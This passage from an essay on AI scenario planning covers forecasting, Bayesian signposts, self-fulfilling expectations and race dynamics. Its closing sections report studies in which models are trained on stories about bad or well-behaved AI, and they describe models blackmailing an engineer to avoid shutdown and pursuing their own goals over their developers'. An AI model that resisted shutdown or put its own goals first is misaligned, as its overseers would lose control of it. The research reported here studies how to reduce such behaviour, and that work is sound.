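Defenders of detailed scenarios can reply that a story stands for a range of similar futures. *AI 2027* puts the theft of an AI model's weights in early 2027, but much of its warning would still apply if the theft came a year later. This reply is reasonable if the author says which details are essential, since otherwise almost any future could count as a success for the scenario.

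One way to define a family is to fix a few conditions and leave the rest open. The Centre for Future Generations began its AI scenarios with nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine parameters give 512 combinations. After discarding those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, the centre grouped the rest into about ten storylines. One of them required automated AI research, a narrow American lead over China and no treaty. The other six parameters could go either way, so before any discards this family contained 64 combinations:

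2⁹ = 512
2⁶ = 64

The family's probability is the probability that all three conditions hold, whatever else happens. A forecaster would need exact definitions to estimate it. The centre's list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as less than one year, but its explanation of which combinations it excluded defines it as at least one year. Two forecasters using these definitions could disagree about whether the lead in the same world is narrow.

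The invented story could stand for all scenarios in which, in 2045, a month without AI and a month's strike by human workers would each cost Britain at least 3 per cent of its annual output. Suppose a forecaster gives this condition a 30 per cent chance. Economists could estimate both losses in 2045, and her Brier score would be 0.98 if the condition held and 0.18 if it didn't.

The family is more likely than the story because it requires fewer things to be true. For the same reason, her 30 per cent estimate does not support the details that the definition leaves out, such as the crews and the rival suppliers.

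Another approach is to ask which scenario the world most resembles. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a large survey of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports on his technology blog that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match in 2030, and 28 per cent to choose a "slow" one.

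These figures aren't the probabilities of the scenarios. For example, a future in which AI progress stopped altogether would be closest to the slow scenario, even if it were far slower. The survey also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, so someone who is 51 per cent sure that the share will be 30 per cent and someone who is 99 per cent sure should both answer "30 per cent", as a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement. The institute's 2026 update, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, includes timelines for the rapid scenario, which are easier to interpret, though someone must still decide when the scenario has arrived.

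### Should planners give numbers at all?

Many scenario planners would refuse to assign a probability to a family of futures. They fear that people will prepare for the most likely future and forget the others, which defeats the purpose of having a set. Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list futures that nobody has imagined. Like the British government, the Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods, because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), several of them leading figures in the field, say in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the method helps managers "without trying to predict the future".

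Forecasters object that "plausible" can mean almost anything. *Understanding “plausibility”*, an article on scenarios for new technologies, finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Suppose two officials agree that the Take-Off scenario is plausible, but one means a 2 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. A precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if Take-Off happened. The first official should expect it to prevent £2 million of damage and the second £40 million, so they disagree about whether to buy it. If they both say only "plausible", they may not notice that they disagree because they have different probabilities in mind.

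Numbers let researchers measure this kind of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A list of scenarios that all the experts called plausible would not have shown either.

Avoiding numbers doesn't stop people from dismissing a future, either. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote scenarios in response to a request in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. The scenarios took account of the growing abilities of private companies and other countries in space. The centre's leaders rejected them in 2006, and many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020 a private company's spacecraft carried NASA astronauts into orbit. Had the team asked the leaders for a probability,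 they might have said 10 per cent, and somebody could have replied that a one-in-ten chance of losing their dominant position was worth preparing for. (The scenarios did eventually influence the centre, which formed partnerships with industry.)

Planners have a good reason to leave out probabilities when the future is distant. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) write in *A Better Crystal Ball* that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they predict events three to five years ahead. Giving some state of the world in 2050 a 23 per cent probability would therefore suggest knowledge that nobody has. But a government can't prepare equally for everything it finds plausible. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States already spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security and point out that preparing for every imaginable threat would leave money for little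 else.

Ramírez and Selin (2014) examined the history of both terms in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*. They argued that planners should combine the two in more ways instead of choosing between them, though they called their own proposals tentative. One sensible combination is to give rough probability ranges to broad families of futures and precise probabilities only to events that people can soon check.

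### Questions about next year

Scoblic and Tetlock propose a way to connect scenarios with probability forecasts. Analysts write long-term scenarios, then choose a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which scenario is emerging. Forecasters give each question a probability and update it as news arrives.

Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will the hospital pay its supplier more than £2 million in 2028?" passes, but "Will the hospital become too dependent on its supplier?" fails because people disagree about what "too dependent" means.

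Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers.

American intelligence agencies have watched for signs of this kind since the early 1960s, but people who have imagined a future tend to see evidence for it everywhere. Exact questions make this harder to do, and a varied cluster of questions reduces the risk of relying on one misleading sign. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything has happened. If good forecasters double their estimate of the chance that China will take the island, from 10 to 20 per cent, the American navy can respond.

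A useful sign must be much more likely in one future than in another, and the growth question also shows how easy it is to choose a weak one. China's economy grew by just over 5 per cent in 2023. This barely counts against the scenario, because growth above 10 per cent was improbable for such a large economy even if China was on its way to triumph.

### Three signs by the end of 2028

Two of the British government's AI scenarios for 2030 can show how to measure this: Transformation Economy, where two companies dominate and firms automate whole roles, and Augmented Growth, where people stay involved in most tasks. Suppose an analyst picks three signs that statisticians could check at the end of 2028 and estimates how likely each would be in the two scenarios:

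| Sign | Transformation Economy | Augmented Growth | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies receive over 70% of British firms' spending on AI | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| British unemployment is above 7% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| At least 12% of British adults use AI for companionship | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Bayes' rule says that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio for each sign. If the analyst begins with even odds and all three signs appear, the odds become 12 to 1 in favour of Transformation Economy, or about 92 per cent:

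1 × 2 × 5 × 1.2 = 12
12 / (12 + 1) ≈ 92%

If unemployment stays low but the other two signs appear, the odds are only about 1.33 to 1, or 57 per cent:

1 × 2 × 0.56 × 1.2 ≈ 1.33

A rise in AI companionship would be the most newsworthy sign, but it barely helps to tell the two scenarios apart because it could happen in either. Wladawsky-Berger reports the expert panel's forecast that 15 per cent of adults will use AI for companionship by 2030, up from 6 per cent in 2025.

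The analyst doesn't have to wait until 2028. With even odds, the two scenarios together imply a 30 per cent chance of high unemployment, halfway between 50 and 10. If good forecasters say 42 per cent, their forecast fits an 80 per cent weight on Transformation Economy:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If forecasters say 60 per cent, no weighting of the two scenarios can match their forecast, because the probability of the sign is no more than 50 per cent in each. Either the analyst has misjudged the scenarios or the forecasters expect a future that the set leaves out.

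This also helps with Shell's objection. The 92 per cent assumes that one of the two scenarios must happen. Suppose the analyst instead starts with 20 per cent for each scenario and 60 per cent for "something else", in which there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing all three signs. Seeing them would then raise Transformation Economy to about 59 per cent and leave "something else" at 37 per cent. Nobody can estimate well how likely the signs are in a future nobody has described, but a rough guess is better than treating that future as impossible.

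Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, within each scenario, one sign doesn't make another more likely. If the analyst added a fourth sign, a sharp rise in unemployment benefit claims, it would mostly repeat the second. Counting both at a ratio of 5 would multiply the odds by 25, when together they justify little more than 5.

### What AI projects have tried

Several recent projects attach forecasts to AI scenarios. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus turned the idea into a five-step method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. After agreeing on the issue, a team writes scenarios and breaks each into drivers, subdrivers and observable signals. It turns the signals into forecast questions, prioritizing those whose answers would be most useful. The team feeds the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios and re-examines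 its assumptions when an answer is surprising. It then briefs policymakers and begins again.

In a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, Metaculus started from four possible states of the world in 2030. It combined experts' views with professional forecasts to look for policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The Foresight Institute published two hopeful futures for 2035 in *Two new AI futures mapped out*, with forecast questions about milestones in each. It offered $5,000 in prizes for comments on the questions. The prizes should produce better arguments, but they don't reward accuracy.

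In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, conditional questions about hypothetical test results (METR, 2025). One question was how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Answers to such questions can fill in a table like the one for 2028, so that the estimates don't all come from one analyst. Eighteen participants are enough to try out the questions but too few for their answers to be conclusive.

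Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and agreeing in advance on triggers for changing a plan. One trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Another is AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. This second trigger would fail the clairvoyance test unless "substantially" were defined.

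They also warn that AI forecasting is an immature field, with too few forecasts whose outcomes are known to show whose probabilities deserve trust. These projects don't test whether officials who use scenarios and forecasts together make better decisions than officials who use only one.

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a probability alone what their own choices would change. The 300 hospitals that share a software supplier could ask forecasters how likely the supplier is to double its price by 2030 if they form a buying group and if they don't. If the answers were 10 and 35 per cent, the hospitals would have a reason to start negotiating with one another. They could later check only the forecast for the choice they made.

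## Can a scenario help bring about what it describes?

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. If the 300 hospitals read that their supplier will probably double its price, they may form a buying group, which may keep the price where it is. The warning would look wrong only because people acted on it. A story can also help make itself true. Medical students who read that software will soon replace radiologists may choose another specialty, and hospitals that can't recruit radiologists will buy the software.

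### How expectations attract money

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on how expectations affect new technologies. In this research, an expectation is a public claim about the future that implies how likely that future is. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology get their momentum from such claims, especially before there is anything to sell. At that stage, investors have to keep funding a product that nobody has shown to be useful. Shared expectations also help firms coordinate, because each can plan around what it thinks the others will do.

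Suppose scan-reading software costs £30 million a year to develop and each hospital would pay £200,000 a year, so the supplier needs 150 customers to cover its costs. No hospital wants software that its maker may soon abandon, so each signs up only if it expects at least 150 to do so. If a popular scenario convinces 200 hospitals that at least 150 will sign up, they all do, the supplier earns £40 million a year, and the scenario comes true. If they expect only 50 to sign up, none does, and the supplier has too few customers, as they expected.

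If the supplier's software missed tumours, no story could save the company. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, considers expectations decisive for a technology's success, but adds that early hype often far exceeds the eventual results. Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment. Expectations seem to help raise money more than they help make a technology work.

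The effect of any one scenario is also hard to isolate. Harro van Lente, in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012), points out that people in science and technology anticipate the future informally all the time, so formal foresight adds to the many expectations they already have. A new AI scenario competes with films, company announcements and investors' forecasts.

### Who decided to close the department?

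A shared expectation can make one choice look inevitable. Technological determinism is the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. Critics object that this assumption leaves out power, culture and the people who decide what to build, and reduces politics to adjusting to technology.

Scenario writers can assume determinism without noticing. "By 2035 AI has replaced most radiologists" attributes the change to technology and leaves out the people whose decisions led to it. A writer can check for this by rewriting the sentence with people as its subjects. The example might become "A regulator allowed software to report scans alone, finance directors stopped replacing radiologists who retired, and a ministry cut training posts." If the writer can't say who decided, or why, the story probably relies on determinism.

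The British government's AI scenarios treat AI capability as a given and leave out any new British policy. This makes them suitable for testing policies, but someone who reads only the finished stories will see a country waiting for technology to arrive.

Someone can claim that a technology is hard to stop without being a determinist. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, explain why a firm that refuses to use AI may lose to its rivals. Their claim is about incentives, so a critic can ask whether a law binding all firms would change them. Backcasting can lead to the opposite mistake from determinism, because it assumes people can deliberately create the future they want.

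### Reading a scenario and acting on it

It is fairly easy to show that officials have read or cited an AI scenario. *AI 2027* reached the American vice-president, JD Vance, within weeks. The blogger Zvi's May 2025 newsletter, *AI #117*, used him as an example of who might read an essay. Vance spoke of a pause in AI development as at least conceivable, and some readers counted this as a success, although he was not announcing a decision.

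In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that people had been "building our world around a fantasy". A mention by the vice-president doesn't establish an effect that large. Marcus also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when one of the scenario's creators moved the date back. This suggests that a vivid date can reduce its authors' later influence, since an official who feels misled once may discount their next warning.

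A peer cited *AI 2027* in the House of Lords in January 2026 when asking how the government was preparing, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister pointed to the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute in 2023, before *AI 2027* existed, so the scenario can't be why it was created.

At a hearing in June 2025, the American congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi used a much older story. He played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and said that the "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress", according to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. He was already working on the bill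 when he showed the clip, so he may have chosen the film to illustrate a view he already held.

None of these cases shows that a scenario changed a decision. The British health department went beyond citing the government's scenarios and used them in its own planning exercise, but that is still not a decision. The evidence from Shell is better, because its former chief economist linked a particular scenario to the purchase of half a nuclear reactor business. For AI, comparable evidence might be a policy draft written before officials read a scenario, the final version, and a note explaining the changes.

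### Do stories about a race cause one?

Critics worry that stories about an AI race between the United States and China will encourage both to race. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an American official values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4 | 0 |
| America races | 3 | 2 |

If the official thinks there is a chance p that China will hold back, the two choices are worth:

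Hold back: 4p
Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. If p is 75 per cent, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75. If a story about China's determination lowers the official's estimate of p to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6. A Chinese official who reads the same kind of story about America may reason the same way, in which case both countries race.

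The reply is that people have to describe a danger to avoid it, and the model supports this too. Suppose the story also convinces the official that a race would end in disaster for everyone, so the outcome where both countries race is worth 0 instead of 2. Racing is then worth only 1.8 at 60 per cent, and holding back is better again. A story about a race therefore contains two claims with opposite effects, that the rival won't stop and that nobody can win, and its influence depends on which one readers believe and remember.

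Krishnamoorthi warned of AI that escapes human control and, in the same speech, said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that another lawmaker at the hearing called AI "the new Cold War" and compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the talk of a race may also have drawn attention to the danger. Beall (2025), a witness, said he was grateful for headlines about "America's AI race with China" because they had at least partly woken people up. A congresswoman told him his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats.

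Evidence that the rival is behind does not necessarily calm people down. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the same committee the following April that China's ambitions in AI "outstrip its abilities", but he still recommended new offices to carry out the president's "mandate for AI dominance".

None of this shows that AI scenarios caused the rivalry. American officials had treated China as a competitor for more than a decade, and a real rivalry leads people to write stories about it. To measure the effect of the stories, researchers could randomly assign officials to read about a race or about a deal before a tabletop exercise, then count how often each group chooses to speed up.

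The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly to give people something better than the lesser evil to advocate, and says of it, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." In the model, a hopeful story like this works by raising p, which helps if the rival will hold back. If the rival won't, the official who believed the story gets the worst outcome in the table, so the inspections in Plan A matter more than its optimism.

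### What AI systems learn from stories about AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI. In post-training, its developers teach it to behave as an assistant. If most of the AI systems described in the pretraining text lie and seize power, a model told it is an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

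Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards. They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. One version used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text mixed with about 1 per cent machine-written articles, stories and film summaries, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

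The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. One question, which they based on *AI 2027*, asks the model whether to design its successor to follow its developers' goals or its own. The added texts covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, whose sources were articles and podcasts. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching texts. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

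| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51 per cent is weak evidence that the third model had learned to prefer misbehaviour. The extra stories about bad AI also made no difference on the textbook questions. The good stories had a much larger effect, which appeared in both sets of questions.

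All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good stories chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad stories now also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on stories about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later. Bad stories still had a lasting effect in some variants where the researchers added them near the end of training.

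The results for bad stories have varied. In an earlier draft, posted online as *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on bad stories still behaved worse than the ordinary one after post-training, by 60 to 46 per cent. The team also claimed that further training on harmless tasks, such as coding, brought back the models' original tendencies. This result disappeared when they used about 100 times as much data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Kyle O'Brien, one of the team, adds that good stories did not stop a model later trained on risky advice from becoming more broadly misaligned.

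### Two companies try it on larger models

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) used the same collection of texts on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. It compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about good AI with one trained on as many about bad AI and one trained on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

On the questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad stories mostly had similar effects. The model trained on good stories was less likely to blackmail, but the one trained on bad stories did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.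 OpenAI suggests that training on any material about alignment may matter more than how the stories end.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Anthropic. Researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, along with stories about admirable AI. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on documents about these principles lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

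These findings are compatible because the methods differed. Anthropic's texts explained a character's principles and reasons at length, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Both companies also evaluated their own models, using tests they had chosen.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI. They found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was falling back on what it had read about AI in general. The Next Web (2026) quotes a firmer statement from Anthropic's researchers, who say they believe the source was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiment doesn't establish this, because good stories could reduce the misbehaviour even if bad stories hadn't caused it. A direct test would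 be to retrain the model without the stories about evil AI. The filtered model in the first study comes closest, but its filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad.

### Should authors write fewer warnings?

The experiments give authors little reason to censor themselves. A scenario of 30,000 words contains roughly 40,000 tokens, and Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of stories during pretraining:

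5,000,000,000 / 40,000 = 125,000 copies

A famous scenario also leads to articles and arguments that repeat it, but one author's share of the training text is still tiny. Developers can do far more by choosing what to train their models on. They could add stories in which AI behaves well without removing the warnings, since the small model that did best was trained on both. Many of its good stories also described a danger, because the AI considered a harmful action before deciding against it.

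Human readers are harder to study. Hopeful scenarios might encourage people to work for a better future or convince them that it will arrive without their help, while warnings might prompt them to act or persuade them that nothing can be done. Patel and Lim claim that feared futures make organisations defensive and, eventually, fatalistic. They refer to fieldwork, but their example is an invented insurer that freezes all change after a minor inquiry, and they report no measurements. Experiments have shown that scenarios can make people more confident or more cautious, but none measured complacency or fatalism, or followed readers to see whether they helped bring a scenario about.

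Until someone does, authors can at least say who could still choose differently and what that person would have to do. A medical school could also run a small test by randomly giving some students a story in which radiology disappears, others a story in which their region pays for 60 radiologists, and the rest only the current vacancy figures. It would then count how many students in each group signed up for a week in the radiology department, and explain the experiment to all of them before they had to choose a specialty.
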